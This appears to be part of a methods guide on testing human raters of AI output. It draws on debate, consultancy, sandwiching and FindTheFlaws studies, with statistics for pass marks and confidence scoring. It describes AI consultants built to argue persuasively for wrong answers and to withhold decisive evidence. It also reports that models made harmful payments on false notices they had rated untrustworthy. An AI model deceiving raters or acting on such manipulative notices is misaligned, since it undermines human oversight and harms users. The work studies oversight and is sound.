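Testers can use published datasets instead of writing their own items. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of questions with worked solutions or arguments, along with the location of the errors, a description of them, or both. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar, and one also includes some law questions. The flaws come from several of the methods described above.

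| Dataset | Content | Where the flaws came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution | The researchers |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 198 very hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts revised them | 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs |
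| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs and also argued for and against each program | Automatic tests and two programmers per problem |
| CELS | 113 questions on law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers | Two or three experts per sentence |

The science items come closest to planted deceptive items. Recchia and colleagues told the specialists that a flawed solution should convince a non-expert, even one with a calculator and time to search the internet. They also asked for a clear first error that other experts would place at the same step. The specialists changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts, which suggests that a model's first draft is often not good enough, although these drafts came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The team also altered the answer choices in 19 questions, most often because the specialists could not write an adequate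 deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues also measured how well experts did on some of the datasets. For each item, the expert judged whether the solution or argument was sound and, if not, said what was wrong with it. An AI grader decided whether the expert had identified the error described in the dataset's notes. In the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared the experts' results with those of the best of eight AI models, the newest from 2025.

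| Material | Experts' verdicts that were correct | Flaws experts named correctly | Flaws the best model named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 57.7% | 34.4% | 80.4% |
| Arguments about code | 92.2% | 59.6% | 76.8% |
| Sentences on law | 89.5% | 58.7% | 81.9% |
| Sentences on surgery | 91.1% | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| Sentences in Lojban arguments | 92.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% |

The medical row shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a single clinician to write the answer key. The clinician approved 92% of the sound answers but also 56% of the flawed ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.8, meaning the clinician could only moderately tell the two apart and leaned strongly towards approval. Recchia and colleagues had chosen most of these questions because GPT-4 got them wrong, and they note that several clinicians together might have done better. Still, if one practising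 clinician would accept more than half of the flawed answers, a tester can't expect ordinary raters to reject them.

The two expert columns differ because experts could often tell that an argument about code was wrong without identifying the error in the notes. Some of these misses may be due to ambiguity rather than failure. On the science questions, which have no human baseline, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the people who wrote the solutions only 78.5% of the time. A tester who asks raters to point to the fault should therefore accept more than one reasonable way of locating it.

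Recchia and colleagues accept that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial, and that the resulting errors may differ from those of a model that is really trying to deceive. The datasets are also public, which is a more practical problem for screening. Raters can find the answers, and AI companies may train models on them, so the sets are safer as practice material or as templates for new items than as hidden tests.

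### Flawed arguments for true answers

An argument can be flawed even when its conclusion is true. A shortened version of the rice example gives a bad argument for a wrong answer:

> India was the largest producer of rice in 2020. It exports more rice than any other country, and no country could export that much without growing more rice than anyone else.

A small change gives a bad argument for the right answer:

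> China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. It had more people than any other country, and no country could feed that many people without growing more rice than anyone else.

The argument about China starts from a true fact and reaches a true conclusion, but the reasoning fails because a country can import rice or feed its people mainly on wheat. The correct verdict therefore depends on whether the tester asks about the conclusion or the reasoning.

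| Question for the rater | India answer | China answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | No | Yes |
| Does the argument establish the answer? | No | No |

If the instructions only ask whether the response is "good", careful raters can disagree about the China answer without any of them making a mistake. Suppose a test has ten items like the India answer and ten like the China answer, and the tester marks all 20 as flawed. A rater who looked up every fact and judged only whether the answers were true would approve the ten true ones. That rater's false acceptance rate would be 50%, even though they approved no wrong answers. Similarly, GopherCite's raters approved "wings" as an answer about Red Bull because their instructions asked whether the quotation supported the claim.

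The question to ask raters depends on how the developer will use the ratings. If the developer wants to reward correct answers, raters should judge the answer. If people will rely on the reasoning, as a student reading a worked proof does, raters should also judge the argument and record the two verdicts separately.

Flawed arguments for true conclusions turn up even when nobody plans them. In the Python650 dataset, programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program. Four of the corrupted TheoremQA solutions also reached the correct answer by accident. If a tester includes correct answers as controls and a model wrote their arguments, about half of those arguments could contain mistakes, and a careful rater who rejected the flawed ones would look too strict.

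These flaws are also hard to find. Experts named the recorded flaw 59.6% of the time when an argument about code ended in the wrong verdict, but only 26.4% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. The best 2025 model named it in 40.1% of the latter cases. Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the verdict was right. They add that experts agreed so little on these items that some may be ambiguous. A tester using such items should keep only those where independent experts point to the same faulty step.

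### Checking the items before use

Whatever their source, the items need two checks. The tester has to know that the fault is real, and that it fools some of the people it is meant to fool. One workable procedure is:

1. Record the correct answer, its source and the exact fault when writing the item.
2. Give the item to at least two experts without that record. They say whether the answer is right, whether the argument is sound and where the first error lies.
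3. Show the record to any expert who missed the fault. If they still dispute it after checking the source, drop the item.
4. Run a pilot in which ordinary raters judge the remaining items under the same instructions and time limits as in the real task.
5. Drop items that fool nobody, and check the key again for items that fool almost everyone.

The experts must give their first verdict independently, because a written explanation can persuade them too. They see the record afterwards because the first verdict alone can't show whether an item is persuasive or unsafe. The item is persuasive if an expert missed the argument's fault at first but accepts it on checking, and unsafe if the expert still rejects the key.

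Knowing how often the model is wrong can also affect experts' verdicts. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of the questions right. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%. That clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%, but some of the gain may have come from general suspicion, because rejecting more answers raises agreement with the key when the model is usually wrong. The other clinicians showed no significant change. Testers can avoid this problem by mixing planted items with sound ones and not revealing the proportion.

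The share of items that can be kept depends heavily on the subject. Recchia and colleagues flagged 97 of the 319 medical questions (30%) as unreliable because neither clinician had chosen the answer in the key. They flagged only 7 of the 198 science questions for disagreements between experts. In the coding set, 32 of the 650 problems went to a university lecturer because the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. The CELS reviewers judged single sentences, and for 18% of them only one reviewer saw a problem. Dropping disputed items makes the key more reliable, but the test then covers subjects with settled answers better than those where experts often disagree. Expert review also takes a lot of time, with the clinicians reporting a median of 29 minutes per question.

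A pilot shows how an item looks to someone who doesn't know the answer, which experts can't judge well. A small pilot is enough to find unpersuasive items. If an item fools none of 30 people, it would probably fool fewer than 10% of people in general. Such an item may still work as an attention check, but it is a poor test of whether raters can resist a persuasive wrong answer. If an item fools 12 of the 30, the true share is probably between 25% and 58%, which is precise enough to justify keeping it.

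Measuring the persuasion effect of a single item takes far more people. Suppose 6 of 30 pilot raters approve "India" without an argument, and 12 of another 30 approve it with one. The observed effect is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. Averaging over 20 such items shrinks the margin to about 5 points, if the responses are independent. A small pilot can therefore show that a set of arguments is persuasive overall, even though it can't rank the individual items.

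Items that fool nearly everyone need rechecking, because they separate raters no better than items that fool nobody and because a wrong answer key would also produce a very high approval rate. If the key is right, the tester might keep a few of these items and follow them up with training.

The tester is more likely to keep items that fooled many pilot raters, and some of those items did so partly by luck. The kept items will usually fool fewer people the next time, so the expected false acceptance rate should come from a new group of raters. Even that rate will probably be higher than the rate at which the same raters approve wrong answers in their ordinary work, because the items were chosen for difficulty.

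### Whether a language model can replace the pilot

Paying 60 people to try out each draft is slow, whereas a model could judge thousands of drafts in an hour. Kanaan and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with people's, which gives some evidence on whether this would work. They asked the model to take the perspective of an average online reader, score each story's credibility from 0 to 1 and predict whether it would spread. The model accepted stories with a score of at least 0.6 that it predicted were likely to spread.

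Two people then rated 180 stories for how trustworthy they would feel to an average reader, on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's decisions. Stories the judge had accepted averaged 3.24, and those it had rejected averaged 2.95. A randomly chosen accepted story would have a higher human rating than a randomly chosen rejected one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the judge's credibility scores and the average human ratings was 0.22.

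The human ratings were noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. The two people gave the same rating only 46% of the time, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.44. The standard correction for this noise raises the judge's correlation to about 0.28, which is still weak. With ratings this noisy, a pilot needs many more than two people.

In a separate test, two people compared pairs of stories on the same topic. In 46 pairs, the judge had accepted only one story and both people agreed on which was more trustworthy. They chose the accepted story in 29 of those pairs (63%), a result that chance could explain. Kanaan and colleagues conclude that the judge is usable as a filter for assembling a large collection, but not as a measure of how deceptive a story is.

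The judge also favoured third-person reports. With the topic and event held constant, it accepted 90% of stories written this way but only 45% of those written as instructions to the reader. When the researchers later generated false notices requesting action from readers, the judge accepted none of the 400 about consumer finance. A tester who relied on this judge would end up with items that all sounded like news reports, and could lose some that people would have believed.

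This evidence only partly settles the question. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one might predict people's ratings better. The stories were mostly true and had no argued answer to approve or reject. The human raters also estimated how much an average reader would trust each story instead of judging it for themselves. A closer test would have a model predict how many pilot raters would approve each planted item and compare its predictions with the actual counts.

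Other results suggest that people and models struggle with different errors. Recchia and colleagues chose the faulty programs in Python650 because GPT-4 had failed to spot their bugs, yet human experts correctly rejected 97.8% of these programs. Those experts were programmers, so ordinary raters might have done worse, but GPT-4's failures were clearly a poor guide to the experts'. In medicine, by contrast, the best model did far better than the clinician.

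In the main experiments by Kanaan and colleagues, five AI models rated the trustworthiness of false notices and were then asked to act on them, for example by making a payment. The models carried out harmful actions on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated as untrustworthy. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. These results are about AI models, not people, but they show that stated trust can be a poor predictor of behaviour and that asking for a rating can change behaviour. A model that stands in for a pilot rater should therefore approve or reject the answer, as the rater would, rather than score its credibility.

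For now, a model is most useful before the pilot. It can discard arguments that contradict themselves, flag claims that need checking and, as in OpenAI's procedure, show that a fault isn't obvious. The tester should also send a random sample of the model's rejects to the human pilot, because that is the only way to find out whether the model is discarding items that would have fooled people.

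## Testing raters on questions only the experimenter can answer

A rater who doubts the India answer can look up the rice harvest in a minute. Other answers take far longer to check, such as an argument about contract law or a claim about a long document the rater hasn't read. The rater must then decide how far to trust an argument they can't verify. A tester can measure how well raters do this by using sandwiching, a design in which participants can't settle the questions alone. Sharma and colleagues used this design in their test on misconceptions.

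### The sandwiching design

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Bowman and colleagues put it into practice in 2022, in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*. The model is "sandwiched" because it can answer the questions better than the participants but not as well as experts. Participants answer with the model's help, and the experimenter marks their answers against the experts' key.

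The original purpose of this set-up was to compare methods of supervision. If a method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, it might also help people supervise a future model that no expert can check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. The same set-up can also test individual people.

Participants may lack the expertise, time or text needed to answer a question. Most people can't settle a question about surgery by thinking harder, although a few will happen to know the answer. A time limit affects everyone, but it favours fast readers. Withholding a text gives the experimenter the most control, especially if the text is an obscure piece of fiction, because then nobody can know the answer from another source.

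### Two arguments and 90 seconds

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) combined a time limit with persuasive arguments. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction, and argue for one of two answers to a question. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect. A tester who needs deceptive items could pay writers the same way.

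The 194 judges, all crowdworkers, had 90 seconds per question and rotated through three conditions. The ranges below cover different ways of choosing the wrong answer.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 63–70% |
| The story and short extracts picked by the writers | 72–74% |
| The story, the extracts and an argument for each answer | 68–72% |

The extracts helped, but adding arguments to them gave no further benefit. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

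The first experiment also contained ordinary attention checks. In the conditions with extracts or arguments, the researchers attached material from a different question to the wrong answer, which made it easy to reject. The median worker got 88.9% of the checks right, and only 6.2% of workers lost access to the task for scoring below 60%. Yet workers got more than a quarter of the real questions wrong, so most of those errors probably came from people who were paying attention.

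Asking people whether they distrust arguments didn't identify the better judges either. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they had come to ignore them, mostly because they found them misleading. The two groups did not differ in accuracy.

### A single adviser who may be wrong

Parrish and colleagues always showed both sides, so they couldn't measure how often a one-sided argument misleads people. In consultancy, a judge hears from only one adviser, the consultant, who knows more than the judge and argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

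Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them competitive debaters, to act as advisers and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers kept questions that everyone answered correctly with unlimited time to read the story, but that most people got wrong with only 45 seconds.

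The adviser had the full story, while the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. The adviser defended one of these answers, chosen at random. The judge could ask questions, and the adviser's replies could quote up to 500 characters of the story per turn. The software highlighted these quotations as genuine. After each turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In a debate version, two advisers defended opposite answers.

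In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments for each turn, and the researchers used the same model to pick the most persuasive. They collected 953 judgements from 21 people on 47 questions. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

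| Adviser | Judges wrong in debate | Judges wrong in consultancy | Judges wrong when the consultant defended the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 16% | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 22% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments (Khan and colleagues) | 12% | 22% | Between about 22% and 44% |

The last column is the judges' false acceptance rate. Khan and colleagues plot theirs without giving the number, but they report that judges made more errors with dishonest consultants than with honest ones. If judges saw equal numbers of each, the rate must be above the overall error rate of 22% and at most 44%, which it would reach only if judges believed every honest consultant.

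GPT-4's low figure arose partly because the judges could tell right from wrong somewhat better with GPT-4, and partly because they were less willing to believe it. They accepted the correct answer from GPT-4 only 74% of the time, whereas the overall figures imply about 88% with human consultants. By the earlier formulas, d′ was about 1.8 with GPT-4 and 1.4 with people, while c was 0.2 with GPT-4 and −0.5 with people. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges could spot GPT-4's lies because it told them badly, but still had some doubt when it answered honestly.

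Choosing the best of several arguments may have made the later model more misleading. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that choosing arguments this way made wrong consultants more persuasive relative to right ones, so the judges' accuracy fell. A tester who uses a model's first attempt could therefore underestimate how easily a rater is misled.

Both teams read the transcripts to find out why judges erred. The most common problem was that the consultant held back the evidence that would have settled the question and the judge failed to draw it out. This happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts on human consultants and 74% of those on GPT-4-Turbo. Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% to rhetoric or style, though the sample was small and this is about two cases out of 25. Raters' results on a test based on consultancy therefore depend heavily on whether they allow for what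 the consultant hasn't shown them.

### Results for individual judges

These experiments compared debate with consultancy, so they provide little evidence about particular judges. Michael and colleagues report that the two best judges together got all 36 of their human debates right, and that the better half of the judges each scored at least 90%. Luck may account for part of this. A judge with the average accuracy of 84% would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time, and the researchers picked out the best records afterwards.

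They also estimated how much judges differed in skill, and found by far the largest differences in consultancy with GPT-4. The estimate rests on 76 sessions, or about four per judge if they all took part, so it is weak evidence that this format is the best for telling raters apart.

Khan and colleagues plot accuracy, confidence and calibration for each of their 21 judges. The judges had similar accuracy in debates and with honest consultants, but their accuracy varied widely with consultants who argued for the wrong answer. But each judge saw only about 11 of those consultants. Even if every judge had the same one-in-three chance of accepting a wrong answer, luck alone would give their measured rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The plots are consistent with real differences in resistance to persuasion, but don't establish how large those differences are.

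Khan and colleagues had already selected these judges from a group of 30, based on their agreement with each other and the quality of their written explanations. They deliberately did not use the answer key, which suits a study of what to do when no key exists. As a way to screen raters, this method has the weakness described earlier, because judges who fall for the same arguments also agree with each other.

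Parrish and colleagues also report correlations between workers' scores in different conditions. Scores with the story alone had a correlation of 0.43 with scores when arguments were present. The correlation between scores with extracts and scores with extracts plus arguments was only 0.15, so scores with extracts explained about 2% of the variation in scores when arguments were added. Some workers had done as few as 10 tasks per condition, which would lower any correlation, but the result is a reason to test raters with arguments present instead of inferring their resistance from other scores.

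### Turning the experiment into a test

To compare individuals fairly, the tester has to give everyone the same material and score each person separately. A practical version would go as follows:

1. Choose questions with a settled answer that raters can't work out alone. Try them on a few people without an adviser. With two possible answers, these people should score close to 50%.
2. Prepare two exchanges for each question, with one defending the correct answer and the other defending the most tempting wrong answer. Give the adviser the same instructions and word limit both times. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when defending a wrong answer, and warn that telling a model its answer is wrong makes this more likely. Different instructions could also produce differences in style that give the answer away.
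3. Let the adviser quote from the source, and mark which quotations are genuine. Otherwise an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and no amount of care would help the rater.
4. Show every rater fixed transcripts. This loses the skill of asking good questions, but it keeps the difficulty equal. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate.
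5. Give each rater equal numbers of right and wrong advisers, and use each story only once per rater. Khan and colleagues assigned the answers at random, so some judges saw more wrong consultants than others.
6. Ask for the probability that each answer is correct, both before and after the rater reads the exchange. Don't reveal any answers until the test is over.
7. Report the rater's false acceptance rate, the share of correct answers accepted and a score for confidence.

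Step 5 makes the test less like real work. Raters who know that an adviser is wrong half the time will rightly be much more suspicious than they would be of a good AI model. But if the adviser is usually right, as in ordinary rating, raters can score well by believing everything.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Some questions came from MMLU, a large set of factual exam questions, and others came from QuALITY and had a five-minute limit. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants benefited from strategies such as cross-examining the model.

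*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with FindTheFlaws, offers a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Its reanalysis of the conversations suggests that participants often gave their own answer when they already knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

Across 399 MMLU questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that cross-examination produced most of the benefit. But participants may have sent more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern, so the evidence for the simpler strategy is indirect.

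The researchers found no such relationship on QuALITY. That fits their explanation, because participants couldn't have known the answers in advance.

A small calculation shows how this strategy can look like good judgement. Suppose a rater knows the answer to 30% of two-choice questions and accepts the model's answer on the rest. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the rater knows the answer. The rater's accuracy is then

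0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

That is better than the model's 75% and the 65% the rater would get by guessing whenever they didn't know the answer. But the rater has never assessed an argument. They catch the model's mistakes only when they already know the answer, so their false acceptance rate is 70%.

If a newer model is right 95% of the time, the rater's advantage over it shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 1.5. If the newer model's remaining mistakes all fall on questions the rater can't answer, the advantage disappears and the false acceptance rate rises to 100%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make the same general point about Bowman's result in *Confirmation bias*, an earlier and longer version of the paper. Participants probably knew things the model didn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

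A screen built from factual questions could therefore select people for knowledge that later models will also have. That knowledge is useful while it helps raters catch mistakes, but having passed the screen earlier wouldn't show when it had stopped helping. Questions about fictional stories largely avoid this problem. With factual questions, the tester can use the probabilities the rater gave before seeing the advice to identify questions on which the rater had no strong view, and score those separately.

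Recchia and colleagues also ran a new experiment with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. They gave 192 people on Prolific four two-choice questions each, on law, surgery or Lojban. Participants could discuss each question with an OpenAI model from 2023.

Those who only talked with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. The difference was statistically significant, so they would have done better by accepting everything the model said. Another group, which also read an argument for each answer, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's result. According to the longer version, seeing both arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. A screen that recorded only overall accuracy might not show this kind of gain, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

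### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants in that experiment had no outside sources, and a real rater often does. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions in the same subjects over several weeks. For every question, a participant went through these steps:

1. They gave a probability for each of the two answers.
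2. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, having heard that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received a list of six points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
3. They gave new probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and then gave final probabilities.

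GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. Participants without the list averaged 74% accuracy and those with it averaged 73%, a difference that chance could explain. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, with a false acceptance rate of 100%.

The research helped on average. The odds participants assigned to the correct answer roughly doubled between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. They also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but in both groups they were still more confident in its wrong answers after research than before.

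Judging by their comments, one reason may be that several looked for evidence against the answer, found none and concluded that it was probably right. One participant said they accepted a legal answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

That reasoning isn't foolish in itself. Suppose a participant starts with 75% confidence because the model is usually right. Suppose also that a search would turn up contrary evidence for 40% of the model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. After a search that finds nothing, the participant's confidence should rise to

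(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 83%

This is the correct response even if the answer later turns out to be wrong. But searches that do find contrary evidence should cut confidence to about 27%, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 60%. More generally, people who weigh evidence correctly will on average lose confidence in wrong answers. These participants gained confidence in them, so they probably overestimated how likely a short search was to expose a mistake.

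Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the results can't show whether people would have done better by researching first. The lists of research points may have been too weak to counter the bias. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

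For a screen, individual results matter as much as averages. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 4 percentage points among participants without the list and 6 among those with it. On a 48-question test, chance alone could make scores vary by about this much. In a statistical model of the confidence ratings, questions varied about three times as much as people did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds). This is another reason to give all raters the same questions, or at least sets of matched difficulty.

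The researchers caution that their findings apply to the simple methods they tested, and that experts or easier questions might give different results. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Even so, the experiment shows that giving raters time to look things up doesn't guarantee they will reject a wrong answer, and may make them more confident in it.

### Scoring confidence when evidence is missing

A rater who can't read the story and hears from only one persuasive adviser may have no good way to tell whether that adviser is honest. Michael and colleagues' judges described this uncertainty, and found these one-adviser "consultancies" considerably harder to judge than debates. The rater may be right to stay unsure. Asking for a probability distinguishes a rater who guessed wrongly with 51% confidence from one who was certain of the wrong answer, which a forced choice can't do.

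The Brier score is a simple way to mark the probability. If p is the probability that the rater gives to an answer, the score is

(p − 1)² if the answer is right, and p² if it is wrong

Lower scores are better. A rater who gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81, while one who gives it 50% scores 0.25. If the answer had been right, the first rater would have scored 0.01 and the second still 0.25. Compared with answering 50%, answering 90% lowers the score by 0.24 when the answer is right but raises it by 0.56 when the answer is wrong.

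Raters do best under this rule by reporting their real belief. If a rater thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right and says so, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the same rater claims 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, if a rater believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q.

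The invented raters below each judge equal numbers of right and wrong advisers.

| Rater | Confidence in right advisers | Confidence in wrong advisers | Average Brier score | Correct if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everyone | 90% | 90% | 0.41 | 50% |
| Is always unsure | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Recognises good evidence but is otherwise unsure | 70% | 50% | 0.17 | 75% |
| Tells right from wrong | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 100% |

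The first two raters look equally good on forced choices, although the first would confidently approve every wrong answer. The Brier score distinguishes them. A rater who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a tester should treat 0.25 as the score for learning nothing from the exchange. As with false acceptance rates, the test needs advisers who are right as well as advisers who are wrong.

Michael and colleagues used a harsher rule. They scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Higher scores are better, and a judge who says 50% at the start and stops gets −1. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, even though they chose the correct answer 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds lowered that average by about 0.2, so without it they would still have done no better than someone who always said 50%.

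Overconfidence alone can produce such a result. A judge who is right 74% of the time but always claims 95% would average −1.18 before any penalty, compared with −0.83 if the same judge claimed 74%. Under the logarithmic score, a judge loses 6.6 points for putting 99% on a wrong answer and an infinite number for putting 100% on it, so one answer could decide the outcome of a short test. The Brier score is safer for screening because a judge can lose at most 1 point on a single answer.

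In every version of the experiment that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were overconfident when they claimed more than 90% confidence. Even in human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a consultancy or a debate. Among judges who began with mainstream views and gave wrong verdicts both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

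Scoring confidence is most useful if raters can also express doubt in their paid work. If the task allows only approval or rejection, a rater who is rightly unsure still has to give a firm verdict, which is then used in training. A developer that collects confidence can send the doubtful cases to an expert instead. Khan and colleagues show the potential benefit in debates that judges read as finished transcripts. When the researchers dropped judgements below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were 94% accurate on those.

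## How many items, what pass mark and what cost

Suppose a tester wants raters who approve no more than 20% of persuasive wrong answers. Each candidate judges ten such answers and passes by approving at most two. By chance, about a third of candidates whose true approval rate is 20% would fail, and about a sixth of those whose rate is 40% would pass. Adding items reduces the effect of chance but costs more, so the tester has to choose the test length, pass mark and budget together.

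### Choosing a pass mark

If a rater approves each wrong item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly x approvals in n items follows the binomial formula:

P(x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick x items out of n. For a rater whose true rate of false acceptance is 20%, the chances of approving zero, one and two of ten items are 10.7%, 26.8% and 30.2%, which add up to a 68% chance of passing. The same calculation gives the other chances of passing.

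| Wrong items | Approvals allowed | True rate 20% | True rate 40% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 38% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 2 | 68% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 88% | 38% | 17% |
| 40 | 8 | 59% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 84% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 12 | 96% | 13% | 0.8% |

With ten items, changing the pass mark reduces either the number of good raters who fail or the number of bad raters who pass, but increases the other. Allowing three approvals instead of two passes many good raters who would otherwise fail, but more than doubles the pass rate of raters who approve 40% of the wrong answers. A 40-item test that allows 12 approvals reduces both kinds of mistake.

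Scaling the pass mark with the number of items, from 2 in 10 to 8 in 40, lowers the 20% rater's chance of passing from 68% to 59%. This rater's true rate equals the pass mark, so a longer test can't determine whether they should pass. The pass mark should lie between the rate the tester wants and the rate the tester finds unacceptable.

The value of a pass also depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose 100 candidates, each either a 20% rater or a 40% rater, take the ten-item test with two approvals allowed. If 50 are 20% raters, about 34 of them pass, along with about 8 of the 40% raters. If only 20 are 20% raters, about 14 of them pass, along with about 13 of the 40% raters, so nearly half of the people hired are raters the tester wanted to avoid.

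Pass marks have often been arbitrary. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, compared three research teams that had paid crowdworkers to label relations described in text. The teams required 67%, 80% and 85% accuracy on gold questions. Bragg and colleagues say researchers usually choose such settings by gut instinct.

In their own method, the tester names a minimum accuracy, and a formula turns it into a penalty for each wrong answer. A tester who has a clearer idea of what a mistake costs can use the same formula in reverse. If a right verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, a rater with accuracy a adds value only when a − (1 − a)c is above zero, which means

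a > c / (1 + c)

A developer who thinks one wrong verdict cancels out three right ones needs raters who are at least 75% accurate. If a wrong verdict cancels out nine, the minimum is 90%.

The test also needs a pass mark for right answers, but adding one fails more good raters. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a candidate who approves 90% of right answers has a 93% chance of reaching it. Combined with the 68% chance of passing on the wrong items, the chance of passing the whole test falls to 63%.

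*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) says that an entry test should cover the different kinds of question in the task. It doesn't give a number of items, but ten wrong answers split among law, medicine and coding would leave only three or four for each. That is far too few to show that a rater who resists bad arguments about code also resists them about medicine.

### Why high scores fall on a second test

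A rater who approves none of ten wrong items is probably both better than average and lucky. The luck won't carry over, so the raters with the best scores will tend to do worse next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

The size of the drop depends on how much raters really differ. Suppose that true false acceptance rates in the pool follow a Beta(4, 6) distribution, a single-peaked curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. After a rater approves x of n wrong items, the expected true rate is

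(4 + x) / (10 + n)

This amounts to adding ten imaginary earlier items, of which the rater approved four. A rater who then approves none of ten real items has an expected true approval rate of 4/20, or 20%. If the rater approves none of 40, the expected rate falls to 4/50, or 8%.

The same calculation for everyone who passes shows how much a longer test improves the group.

| Test | Candidates who pass | Passers' average rate on the test | Passers' average true rate |
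|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong items, at most 2 approvals | 26% | 14% | 27% |
| 40 wrong items, at most 11 approvals | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Unlimited items, best 26% of candidates | 26% | 22% | 22% |

A tester who reported the ten-item scores would claim a false acceptance rate of 14% for a group whose true rate is 27%. The 40-item test gives a much more accurate figure, but it lowers the group's true rate by only three percentage points, and no test could lower it by more than about five without passing fewer people. A tester who mainly wants a better group therefore gets most of the improvement from the first ten items. To measure how good the group is, it's cheaper to give a second set of fresh items to those who passed than to give a long test to everyone.

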